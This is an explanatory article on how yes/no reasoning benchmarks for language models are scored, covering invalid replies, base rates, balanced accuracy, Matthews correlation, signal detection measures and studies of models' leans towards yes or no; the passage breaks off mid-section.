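# What accuracy hides in yes/no reasoning benchmarks: fixed answers, paraphrase inconsistency and failure on parameter-dependent questions

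## How a yes/no benchmark is scored and what the score leaves out

A binary reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with one of two correct answers, such as yes or no. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model reasons. The score is usually a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly. *LogicBench* (2024), from Arizona State University and Microsoft Research, is a typical example. It has 1,520 such questions covering 25 patterns of inference. In one of them, Liam will order pizza if he finishes work early, and he doesn't order pizza. The model must decide whether this implies that he didn't finish early, and the correct answer is yes. *LogicBench* uses fixed answers because open-ended replies are harder to mark and to compare between models.

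A model can score well on a yes/no benchmark even if it tends to give the same answer whatever the question, changes its answer when the question is reworded, or ignores a number that the correct answer depends on. This grouping of failures comes from *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026), which introduces a true/false benchmark about dynamical systems (systems that evolve over time according to a rule). Each failure has also been studied more widely.

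### From a reply to TRUE, FALSE or invalid

A model's reply is text, and a scoring program has to turn it into a verdict. The simplest way is to ask for a one-word reply. Thomas instructed models to "Reply with only TRUE or FALSE" and limited most of them to 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That limit leaves no room to reason in writing first, so this is direct answering. Thomas allowed 1,024 tokens for models that reason internally.

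The program then searches the reply for an answer, usually with regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "answer is" followed by a label. Small variations in phrasing or layout can make the program misread the answer or find none, as *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) points out. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. On one multiple-choice science test in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 98.7% of the replies from EuroLLM 1.7B and on 0.0% of those from the larger EuroLLM 9B. In *ScopeBench* (2026), 17 of 21 models gave no unreadable replies. Asking a small model to reason before answering can also make its replies unreadable. When Thomas did so with LLaMA 3.1-8B, a 2024 model, 66 of its 68 replies on one group of questions contained no readable verdict.

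Evaluators treat invalid replies in different ways, and the choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a model is asked 100 yes/no questions and gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 replies that the scoring program cannot read.

- Thomas counts an invalid reply as incorrect, which would give an accuracy of 60%.
- *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves invalid replies out of the scoring, which would give 60 out of 80, or 75%.
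- *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random answer. On a yes/no test about half of these would be right, for a score of around 70%.
- *ScopeBench* keeps invalid replies in the total but does not count them as errors. The error rate would be 20%, which a hasty reader could take for an accuracy of 80%.

An accuracy figure should therefore come with the invalid rate and the rule for handling it.

An evaluator can avoid invalid replies altogether by using the model's probabilities instead of its text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this. For each candidate answer, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question and the tokens before them. The candidate with the higher total can then count as the model's answer. This method always yields an answer, though possibly not the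 one the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the written answer in models trained to follow instructions, and found a large mismatch between the two. The paper left for further study whether scoring the whole candidate answer has the same defect.

### The four counts and the accuracy formula

Once every reply is either TRUE or FALSE, each question falls into one of four cells. The resulting table is the confusion matrix.

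| | Model answers TRUE | Model answers FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is TRUE | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Correct answer is FALSE | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three ratios follow from the counts, where N is the total number of questions:

- Base rate: p = (TP + FN) / N, the share of questions whose correct answer is TRUE.
- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of TRUE questions answered TRUE.
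- True negative rate: TNR = TN / (TN + FP), the share of FALSE questions answered FALSE.

*Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), a paper on models that predict the biological effects of chemicals, uses the medical terms prevalence for the base rate, sensitivity for TPR and specificity for TNR. It also distinguishes the base rate, which describes the test and is fixed before any model is tested, from TPR and TNR, which describe the model.

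Accuracy combines all three. By definition it is (TP + TN) / N. There are p·N TRUE questions, and the model gets a share TPR of them right, so TP = TPR·p·N. There are (1 − p)·N FALSE questions, so TN = TNR·(1 − p)·N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR

The formula also holds when invalid replies count as incorrect, provided they stay in the denominators of TPR and TNR.

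Accuracy is thus an average of TPR and TNR, weighted by the shares of TRUE and FALSE answers that the test's creators included. A model with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 scores 87% on a test where 90% of the answers are TRUE, but 67.5% on a test where 25% are TRUE. Guesné and colleagues use synthetic data to construct two test sets, with base rates of 60% and 90%, where TPR and TNR are both lower on one set than on the other, yet accuracy is higher.

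The formula also gives the score of a constant responder, a model that returns the same answer to every question. If it always answers TRUE, its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0, so its accuracy is p. If it always answers FALSE, its accuracy is 1 − p. *LogicBench* has 520 questions with the answer yes and 1,000 with the answer no, so a model that always answered no would score 66%. The imbalance arises because *LogicBench* turns each conclusion into variants that do and do not follow from the story, which for some of the longer inference patterns produces three "no" questions for every "yes". *LogicBench* also reports results for the two labels separately, which guards against misreading the total.

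Balancing the test at p = 0.5 removes the constant responder's advantage, but accuracy can still hide a bias towards one answer. A model with a TPR of 0.4 and a TNR of 0.9 scores 65% on a balanced test, and so does a model with 0.65 on both, so readers can't recover the two rates from accuracy alone.

### Three models that score 75%

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about whether a particular system is chaotic at a stated setting. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule but is so sensitive to its starting point that long-range prediction fails. The correct answer is TRUE for 25 questions and FALSE for 75.

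One of the systems is the logistic map, a simple model of population growth in which a population x becomes r·x·(1 − x) at the next step. It is a textbook example of chaos, but it becomes chaotic only when the growth rate r reaches about 3.57. At r = 3.2 the population ends up alternating between two values, so the answer to "Is the logistic map chaotic at r = 3.2?" is FALSE.

**Model A** says FALSE to everything. It is right on the 75 FALSE questions.

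**Model B** changes its answer with the wording. It answers FALSE to the question above and TRUE to "Does the logistic map behave chaotically when r is 3.2?" The test contains one wording of each question, and B answers 75 of those wordings correctly.

**Model C** gives the textbook answer for each system and ignores the stated setting. It labels the logistic map chaotic whatever the value of r. The textbook answer is correct for 75 of the 100 questions.

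| Model | TP | FN | TN | FP | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always FALSE | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| B: depends on wording | 19 | 6 | 56 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75% |
| C: ignores the setting | 19 | 6 | 56 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75% |

The description of Model A determines all four of its counts. The descriptions of B and C determine only the total of 75, and the table shows one possible split, deliberately the same for both.

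A TPR of zero identifies the constant responder. B and C are harder to identify because they share all four counts, so every statistic computed from the confusion matrix is the same for both, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely answers track the correct ones. A model that works through each question properly but gets a quarter of them wrong could also have these counts. Adding ten thousand more questions of the same kind would only make the same estimates more precise. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formally makes the point that if two ways of behaving produce identical responses to everything a test contains, extra data cannot separate them, and the test has to include a different kind of observation.

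### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

That different kind of observation comes from asking a second version of the same question. An answer-preserving edit, such as rewording the question about r = 3.2, leaves the correct answer unchanged. An answer-changing edit alters it. For example, the logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.9, so changing r to that value makes the correct answer TRUE. A competent model gives the same answer after the rewording and a different one after the change in r. A test with a single question per item can't check either requirement, because both involve comparing two answers.

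The idea predates current models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) borrowed it from software engineering for a testing method called CheckList, which distinguishes invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a specified way. In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked dataset creators to make small edits to their own test questions that change the answer. In one example, a pair of photographs comes with the statement that two similar-looking chow dogs are face to face in one image, which is TRUE. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes it FALSE. Under their consistency measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a contrast set correctly. Performance across ten datasets fell by up to 25%. They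 also note that nobody can write every nearby question, so a contrast set can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model is competent.

A test that uses only answer-preserving edits or only answer-changing edits is easy to pass. Model A always says FALSE, so rewording a question never changes its answer. A model that switched its answer whenever anything in the question changed would do well on answer-changing edits, provided its original answers were right. Luo and colleagues checked this with seven simulated response rules, including an ideal reasoner, a rule that keeps its old answer after an edit, one that reacts to any edit and one that always gives the same label. On the original questions alone, all seven looked identical. Adding answer-changing edits split them into two groups, and adding answer-preserving edits as well split them into three. To separate all seven, the test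 also had to vary the answer labels and how the answers were read.

They then tried the approach on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The logic problems had three possible answers (TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN), and the models could output only those labels. The models answered 62% of the original questions correctly. That fell to 32% when they also had to answer correctly after the edit that changed the answer and keep their answer after the edit that preserved it.

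Part of this large gap is due to arithmetic. If a model answers each version correctly 62% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 38% of the time. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which consistency scores are possible at a given accuracy. For example, if questions come in pairs and accuracy is 75%, the share of pairs with both answers right must lie between 50% (when each error falls in a different pair) and 75% (when errors fall two to a pair). Luo and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their edits. The answer-changing edits replaced a supporting statement, while the answer-preserving edits added an unrelated fact, so the two kinds differ in length and vocabulary as well as in their effect on the answer.

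Evaluators also need to compare individual answers before and after an edit, not just the overall accuracies. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, treat stable accuracy as a mark of real reasoning when a problem changes form but keeps its meaning. That is a reasonable requirement, but an unreliable model can meet it. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, altered logical operators in problems without changing the correct answer, for example by swapping an "or" for an "and". Gemma3-27B, a 2025 model that reasoned in writing before answering, scored 81.2% on one dataset before any edit and 82.1% after either one or two edits. Its accuracy barely changed because answers kept switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right in roughly equal numbers. Thatikonda and colleagues therefore report a flip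 rate, the share of questions on which the model's correctness changed.

Using only one kind of answer-changing edit may not distinguish two different failures. If r goes from 3.2 to 3.9, Model A still answers FALSE and Model C still answers TRUE, so an evaluator who records only whether the answer changed cannot tell A, which always gives the same answer, from C, which ignores one input. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that report a quantity, such as the speed of a droplet filmed against a ruler. Establishing that a model uses all n of its inputs requires at least n independent edits, and making one edit larger does not replace adding another. The proof covers numerical outputs of a particular mathematical form, so it applies to yes/no answers only by analogy. In the invented test, the additional edit would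 replace the logistic map with a simple pendulum, which is never chaotic. C's answer would then change to FALSE, while A's would stay the same.

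## Measuring a preference for one answer

A model that always answers FALSE is easy to detect because its TPR is zero, but one that answers FALSE too often is harder to judge because it still gets some TRUE questions right. An evaluator has to measure how well the model distinguishes TRUE questions from FALSE ones and, separately, how strongly it favors FALSE. Thomas calls such a preference "prior collapse".

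This section uses Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B as its example. The model answered Thomas's 40,886 questions directly and scored 60.2%, with a TPR of 0.32 and a TNR of 0.88. The test had a base rate of 49.5%. For every 1,000 questions, these rates give roughly the following results.

| | Model answers TRUE | Model answers FALSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is TRUE | 158 | 337 | 495 |
| Correct answer is FALSE | 61 | 444 | 505 |

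The simplest measure of a preference for one answer is the predicted TRUE rate, the share of all questions that the model answers TRUE. Here it is 219 out of 1,000, or about 22%. (Thomas reports 21.6%; the difference comes from rounding TPR and TNR.) TRUE is the correct answer to 49.5% of the questions, so the model answers TRUE less than half as often as it should.

This comparison is reliable only when the test is close to balanced, because the predicted TRUE rate, p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR), depends on the base rate p as well as on the model. Suppose that only 10% of the answers were TRUE and LLaMA kept the same TPR and TNR. It would answer TRUE 14% of the time, and an evaluator who compared that with the base rate would wrongly conclude that the model leans slightly towards TRUE. The comparison can also suggest a lean where there is none. A model that was right on 64% of TRUE questions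 and 64% of FALSE ones would answer TRUE 39% of the time on the same test, because it would get 36% of the many FALSE questions wrong.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so TRUE and FALSE questions count equally, however many there are of each. For LLaMA it is (0.32 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.60. Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1, which gives 0.20. The two measures contain the same information on different scales, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2 (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*). J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for any model that ignores the question, whether it always answers FALSE or answers TRUE at random half the time or a fifth of the time.

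Chicco and colleagues explain J by imagining unprepared students who copy a fraction of the correct answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. In simulations, J equals the copied fraction, whatever the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and however much the students favour "yes" when they guess. LLaMA's rates fit a student who knows 20% of the answers and guesses TRUE 15% of the time on the other 80%. That student would answer TRUE to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32% of the TRUE questions and 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of the FALSE ones. Other processes could produce the same rates, so this is a way to interpret J and not a finding about how the model works.

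On a balanced test, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, because setting p to 0.5 in the accuracy formula gives 0.5·TPR + 0.5·TNR, the definition of balanced accuracy. Thomas's test is nearly balanced, with a base rate of 49.5%, so LLaMA's 60% is not inflated. Thomas uses LLaMA to illustrate how a model can raise its accuracy "by exploiting class priors", but the priors on this test offer almost no gain, since a model that always answered FALSE would score only 50.5%.

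Accuracy hides how the errors here are split between TRUE and FALSE questions. On a balanced test of 100 questions, LLaMA would get 34 TRUE questions and 6 FALSE ones wrong, for a total of 40. A model with a TPR and TNR of 0.60 would also get 40 wrong, but 20 of each kind. Someone who relied on LLaMA to spot chaotic systems would miss two thirds of them.

### The same model at other base rates

Accuracy on an unbalanced test also misleads about the number of errors. In the table, LLaMA's TPR and TNR stay fixed and only the share of TRUE answers in the test changes.

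| Base rate | Accuracy | Best constant responder | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% (always FALSE) | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 49.5% | 60% | 50.5% (always FALSE) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 38% | 90% (always TRUE) | 0.60 | 0.13 |

At a 10% base rate of TRUE answers, accuracy rises by 22 points to 82%, although the model is no better at telling TRUE from FALSE. This accuracy is still below the 90% that the model would score by always answering FALSE.

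Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls balanced accuracy macro recall and finds that it is one of very few common measures that do not change with the base rate. The paper also shows that it equals the accuracy the model would have if the questions were reweighted so that each answer was equally common.

In practice, even balanced accuracy can change when the share of TRUE answers changes. A new set of questions with fewer TRUE answers may also be harder or easier, which would change TPR and TNR. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows with simulated data that mistakes in the answer key matter too. If a random 5% of the labels in the key were wrong, LLaMA's measured J would be 0.18 on a balanced test and 0.13 at a base rate of 10%, because when TRUE answers are rare, a large share of the questions marked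 TRUE are really mislabelled FALSE ones.

### Does the Matthews correlation coefficient depend on the base rate?

The last column of the table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, the model's answers and the correct answers. In terms of the four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

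With the counts per 1,000 questions given above, the numerator is 158 × 444 − 61 × 337 = 49,595 and the denominator is about 206,800, so MCC is 0.24.

Thomas uses MCC as the main measure and describes it as "invariant to class balance", citing Chicco and Jurman (2020), *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. That paper does call MCC "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue", but the invariance it states is that MCC stays the same if the evaluator swaps the labels TRUE and FALSE. Swapping the labels also swaps TPR and TNR, and turns a base rate of 10% into one of 90%. If the base rate changes but the model's TPR and TNR do not, MCC changes. The two cases are easy to confuse. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, says that MCC is invariant to class swapping and explains this as "the positive result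 becoming the majority class", which could describe either swapped labels or a changed base rate.

The 2021 paper by Chicco and colleagues contains the formula that settles the matter. Writing b for the predicted TRUE rate:

MCC = J · √[p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b))]

For LLaMA at a base rate of 49.5%, this is 0.20 × √(0.250 / 0.171) = 0.24. At 10%, b falls to 0.14 and the result is 0.20 × √(0.090 / 0.120) = 0.17. Opitz reaches the same conclusion by a general argument and lists MCC among the measures that depend on the base rate. The claim of invariance is therefore wrong, except at one point on the scale. A model that ignores the question has a J of 0, so its MCC is 0 at every base rate. (For a constant responder the original formula gives 0/0, and Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value.)

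MCCs from benchmarks with different base rates are therefore not comparable. Chicco and colleagues give the example of two classifiers in separate publications. The first has a TPR and TNR of 0.7 and an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset. The second is better on both kinds of case, with a TPR and TNR of 0.8, but its MCC is only 0.3 because only 5% of its dataset is positive. A low MCC also doesn't show that a model is guessing. In another of their examples, a classifier with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.95 has an MCC of 0.136 because only about one case in a thousand is positive.

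Thomas also says that MCC penalises prior collapse. This is true when the collapse is total, because MCC is then 0, but a partial lean can raise the score. The formula divides by b(1 − b), which shrinks as the model's answers become more lopsided, and Opitz notes that MCC favours classifiers with uneven predictions for this reason. On a balanced test, a model with a TPR and TNR of 0.60 has an MCC of 0.20. LLaMA makes the same number of errors but leans heavily towards one answer, and its MCC is 0.24. This effect changes a ranking in Thomas's results. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model that also answered directly, has a higher balanced accuracy than LLaMA (0.613 against 0.599) but a lower MCC (0.228 against 0.240), because it answers TRUE 56% of the time and so gets almost no boost from the formula.

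Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC for most purposes because it is high only if the model does well on both TRUE and FALSE questions and both its TRUE and FALSE answers are mostly right. Whether its answers are mostly right matters to someone who has to act on one. When the base rate falls from 49.5% to 10%, the share of LLaMA's TRUE answers that are correct falls from 72% to 23%, and the fall in MCC reflects that loss. But a reasoning benchmark's base rate usually results from how its creators wrote the questions, and it need not resemble any situation in which people use the model. J or the two separate rates are therefore better for describing the model itself.

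### The competence floor

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a study of 29 models, propose a stricter measure. Their competence floor is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is yes and one on questions whose correct answer is no:

floor = min(TPR, TNR)

A model can have a decent average accuracy while doing very badly on one kind of question, so the minimum accuracy across the kinds of question is preferred to the average. The minimum is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 0.5 for a fair coin, and close to 1 for a competent model.

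LLaMA's floor is 0.32, which is worse than a coin. Yet the coin has no ability to tell TRUE from FALSE, and LLaMA has some: it answers TRUE to 32% of the TRUE questions and to only 12% of the FALSE ones. The floor comes out this way because it mixes skill with leaning. The lower of two numbers is always their average minus half the gap between them, so:

floor = balanced accuracy − |TPR − TNR| / 2

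For LLaMA that is 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32. A floor above 0.5 proves some skill, because TPR and TNR then add up to more than 1, but a floor below 0.5 can mean that the model is guessing, favors one answer, or both.

The floor and J can lead to very different conclusions, as *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) shows. Its test asks whether a sentence contains a grammatical error, in 30 languages, with 50 faulty and 50 correct sentences in each. On average, 53 models, each at its best setting (which for some included reasoning), flagged 44% of the faulty sentences and passed 54% of the correct ones. This gives a floor of 0.44, well above LLaMA's 0.32 on a different test, but a J of −0.02, which is no better than guessing. The low J is partly by design, since the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models had misjudged. The two best models also rank differently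 on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and passed 58% of the correct ones, while Claude Fable 5 flagged 72% and passed 62%. Gemini is therefore slightly ahead on J, at 0.36 to 0.34, and Claude is ahead on the floor, at 0.62 to 0.58.

Hasan and colleagues report a signed bias, TPR − TNR, alongside the floor. For LLaMA it is −0.56, which indicates a lean towards no. The two values together are much more useful than the floor alone because a reader can recover both rates from them.

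### Separating skill from leaning with signal detection theory

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A person listening for a faint tone may often report it because they hear well or because they are inclined to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, say the theory applies whenever people must distinguish between two types of stimulus. Its formulas require only TPR and TNR.

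Under the theory, each question on a true/false test produces some amount of evidence for TRUE, which varies between questions but is higher on average when the correct answer is TRUE. The model answers TRUE whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed cut-off, called the criterion. In the simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes for human vision, the evidence follows one bell curve for questions whose answer is TRUE and another of the same width for questions whose answer is FALSE. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means the model leans towards answering FALSE.

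d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ · [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, where z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. For LLaMA, z(0.32) is −0.468 and z(0.12) is −1.175. So d′ is −0.468 + 1.175 = 0.71, which indicates weak but real skill, and c is half of 1.643, or 0.82, which indicates a strong preference for FALSE.

These two numbers, unlike the other measures, let us predict how accurate LLaMA would be without its preference for one answer. If it kept its d′ of 0.71 but moved its criterion to the midpoint, TPR and TNR would both equal the share of a standard bell curve below d′/2, which is 64%. On this account, the preference lowers the model's accuracy on a balanced test by about 4 points, and most of its errors come from weak discrimination.

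The 64% figure depends on the bell-curve assumption, however. The student who knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest fits LLaMA's TPR and TNR just as well. If that student started guessing TRUE and FALSE equally often, the score would be 20% + 40% = 60%, the same as before. An evaluator cannot tell from one pair of rates which account is right, but one with access to the model's probabilities could find out by moving the cut-off for answering TRUE and recording TPR and TNR at each position. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Mistral-7B, with a TPR of 0.67 and a TNR of 0.55, has a higher balanced accuracy than LLaMA but a lower d′, at 0.57.

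A lean is not always a mistake. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the criterion that earns the most reward for a given sensitivity. When both kinds of error cost the same, it is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When 49.5% of the answers are TRUE, the best criterion for LLaMA is 0.03, so its actual criterion of 0.82 is far too high. A criterion of 0.82 would be ideal if 36% of the answers were TRUE. If only 10% were TRUE, the best criterion would be about 3.1, and a model using it would answer TRUE to fewer than one question in a thousand. A constant FALSE beats LLaMA on such a test because, with so little skill and so few TRUE questions, almost any TRUE answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

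The formulas break down when TPR or TNR is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually apply a small correction, such as the log-linear one used in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of human perception. It adds 0.5 to the number of TRUE answers in each group and 1 to the number of questions in the group. On an unbalanced test, this can give a positive d′ to a model with no skill. For example, a model that always answers FALSE on a test with 25 TRUE questions and 75 FALSE ones has corrected rates of 0.5/26 and 0.5/76, which give a d′ of 0.41. J is correctly 0 for this model and needs no correction.

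### Testing whether a model does better than chance

Even a model that ignores the questions will rarely get an MCC of exactly 0 on a finite test, so an evaluator needs to know how large a value luck could produce. The standard test for a two-by-two table is Pearson's chi-square test, whose statistic is N·(TP·TN − FP·FN)² divided by the product of the four row and column totals. That is the square of MCC multiplied by N, the number of questions:

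χ² = N · MCC²

If the model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, N × MCC², where N is the number of questions, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. MCC is therefore significant at the 5% level when it is further from zero than 1.96/√N. This threshold is about 0.24 for 68 questions, 0.14 for 200 and 0.06 for 1,000.

For LLaMA, the statistic is 40,886 × 0.24² ≈ 2,355. Thomas describes LLaMA's performance as "near-chance", which is fair given how small the effect is, but chance alone could not plausibly have produced it. The test assumes that the questions are independent, and many of Thomas's concern the same systems or reword the same fact, so 2,355 overstates the evidence. Even so, an MCC of 0.24 would be significant with only 67 independent questions.

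Statistical significance is also weak evidence that a model is useful. If LLaMA took an equally long test with a base rate of 10%, its statistic would still be above 1,200, but it would score lower than a model that always answers FALSE.

To plan a test, an evaluator has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. Suppose that a model's true MCC is 0.2. With 96 questions, the expected result sits right on the threshold, and the evaluator would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the approximate requirement is:

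N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 196

For a 90% chance the number rises to about 263. Halving the MCC to be detected makes the test four times as long.

Evaluators should also report a margin of error. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, note that many studies compare MCCs without one, and derive several ways to calculate it. By their simplest method, LLaMA's 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.01 on the full set of questions, assuming independence, but ±0.13 on a sample of 200. Another of their methods uses Fisher's z transformation to account for the skew often found in MCC estimates. Burkert and colleagues, with 3,000 sentences per model, report intervals of ±0.03 to ±0.04 and advise readers not to rank models whose MCCs differ by less than 0.05.

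Comparing two models on the same questions needs a different calculation, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Treating their scores as independent therefore gives the wrong margin of error for the difference between them. Itaya and colleagues provide methods for this paired case, which use counts of the questions that both models got right, both got wrong, and only one got right, with separate counts for TRUE and FALSE questions.

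## Why models lean towards yes or no, and how far it can be corrected

A model's lean towards one answer can come from the prompt rather than the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They gave it a few solved examples and then a new case to answer directly. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most common answer among the examples, though an answer near the end of the prompt could outweigh the majority. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 labelled film reviews Positive or Negative. After three Positive examples and a final Negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative, although only half of them were. With another prompt, reversing the order of two examples cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

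The words used as answer labels also affect which answer a model favours. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how often each word occurs in the training text. Across the 14 topics, a label's general frequency correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it (0.67).

### Twenty-nine models on "probably", "might" and "must"

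Strong leans appear in recent models as well as in GPT-3. In their July 2026 study, the source of the competence floor, Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words of uncertainty. For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there? The correct answer is yes, because anything probable is possible. The reverse inference, from "might" to "probably", is invalid.

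The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. Each inference appears with an affirmative question ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"). Combining validity with question form gives four cells, and the correct answer is yes in two and no in two. The table shows the accuracy in each cell of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, a large one from 2026.

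| Inference | Question | Correct answer | Qwen3-0.6B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Affirmative | Yes | 99.7% | 89.2% |
| Valid | Negated | No | 16.0% | 76.2% |
| Invalid | Affirmative | No | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Invalid | Negated | Yes | 87.8% | 24.8% |

Qwen3-0.6B answers yes to almost everything. It averages 94% accuracy on cells where the correct answer is yes and 9.5% on cells where it is no, so its floor is 0.095. Its overall accuracy of 54.8% hides this pattern because it looks like the result of guessing.

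Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the value for a coin flip. The best was Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 Google model, with a floor of 0.675 and an accuracy of 81.8%. These results describe direct answering, since Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read only the first word of each answer.

The study's weak point is its negated questions. One wording begins "Does it not follow that...?", which English speakers often use to invite agreement. Someone who replies "yes" may well mean that it does follow, but the answer key is based on the literal reading, in which "yes" means that it does not follow, so that reply counts as wrong. Accuracy across all the models was 29.2% on this wording and between 49% and 58% on the other negated wordings.

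A matched comparison suggests that the ambiguity is largely responsible, at least for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, scored 78.5% on questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 17.5% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". If the answer key had treated the "not" versions as requests for agreement, the second score would have been about 82%. Sonnet probably followed the logic equally well both times but interpreted the "not" versions as many people would.

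Hasan and colleagues reply that the leans do not depend on negation. When they recalculated the floor from affirmative questions alone, 10 of the 29 models were above 0.5, and the new floors correlated at 0.90 with the old ones. They also checked whether the result could be explained by "valid" patterns that a competent reasoner might contest. With only the uncontroversial patterns, the number of models above 0.5 was again 10.

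This reply works for the weak models. Qwen3-0.6B has an affirmative-only floor of 0.03, so awkward negation doesn't explain its lean. But the strongest models' floors rise sharply when the negated questions are excluded, which the count of models above 0.5 doesn't show. Opus 4.7's floor rises from 0.57 to 0.87 and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.675 to 0.977. Most of their shortfall therefore comes from the negated questions, and the study is poor evidence that they have a fixed preference for yes or no.

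### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

When a model says yes too often, it may favor the word "yes", the option that the prompt lists first, or an affirmative verdict in any form. An ordinary yes/no question cannot separate these preferences, because the same reply is consistent with all three. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) introduces a set of questions that can separate them. The study covers ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million replies collected between June and August 2026.

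The questions concern 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. They have no agreed correct answers, so TPR and TNR do not apply. Huang instead looks for contradictions between opposite questions. One question asks whether the model approves of an action and the other asks whether it opposes the same action, with every other word unchanged. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" expresses support (the "approve" question), and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when "no" does (the "oppose" question). Two quantities follow from this flip pair:

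z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, measures the model's view of the action, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favor). The second, b, measures its lean towards "yes". A consistent model that supports the action 80% of the time has p₊ = p₋ = 0.8, so z is 0.6 and b is 0. A model that says "no" to both questions 95% of the time has p₊ = 0.05 and p₋ = 0.95, so z is 0 and b is −0.9. This model leans strongly towards "no" and shows no view of the action.

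To find out how much of b is due to the order of the options, Huang asked each pair twice, listing "yes" first and then "no" first. A preference for the word "yes" pushes b the same way both times, whereas a preference for the first option changes direction. Half the sum and half the difference therefore separate the two:

word term = ½ (b with yes first + b with no first)

position term = ½ (b with yes first − b with no first)

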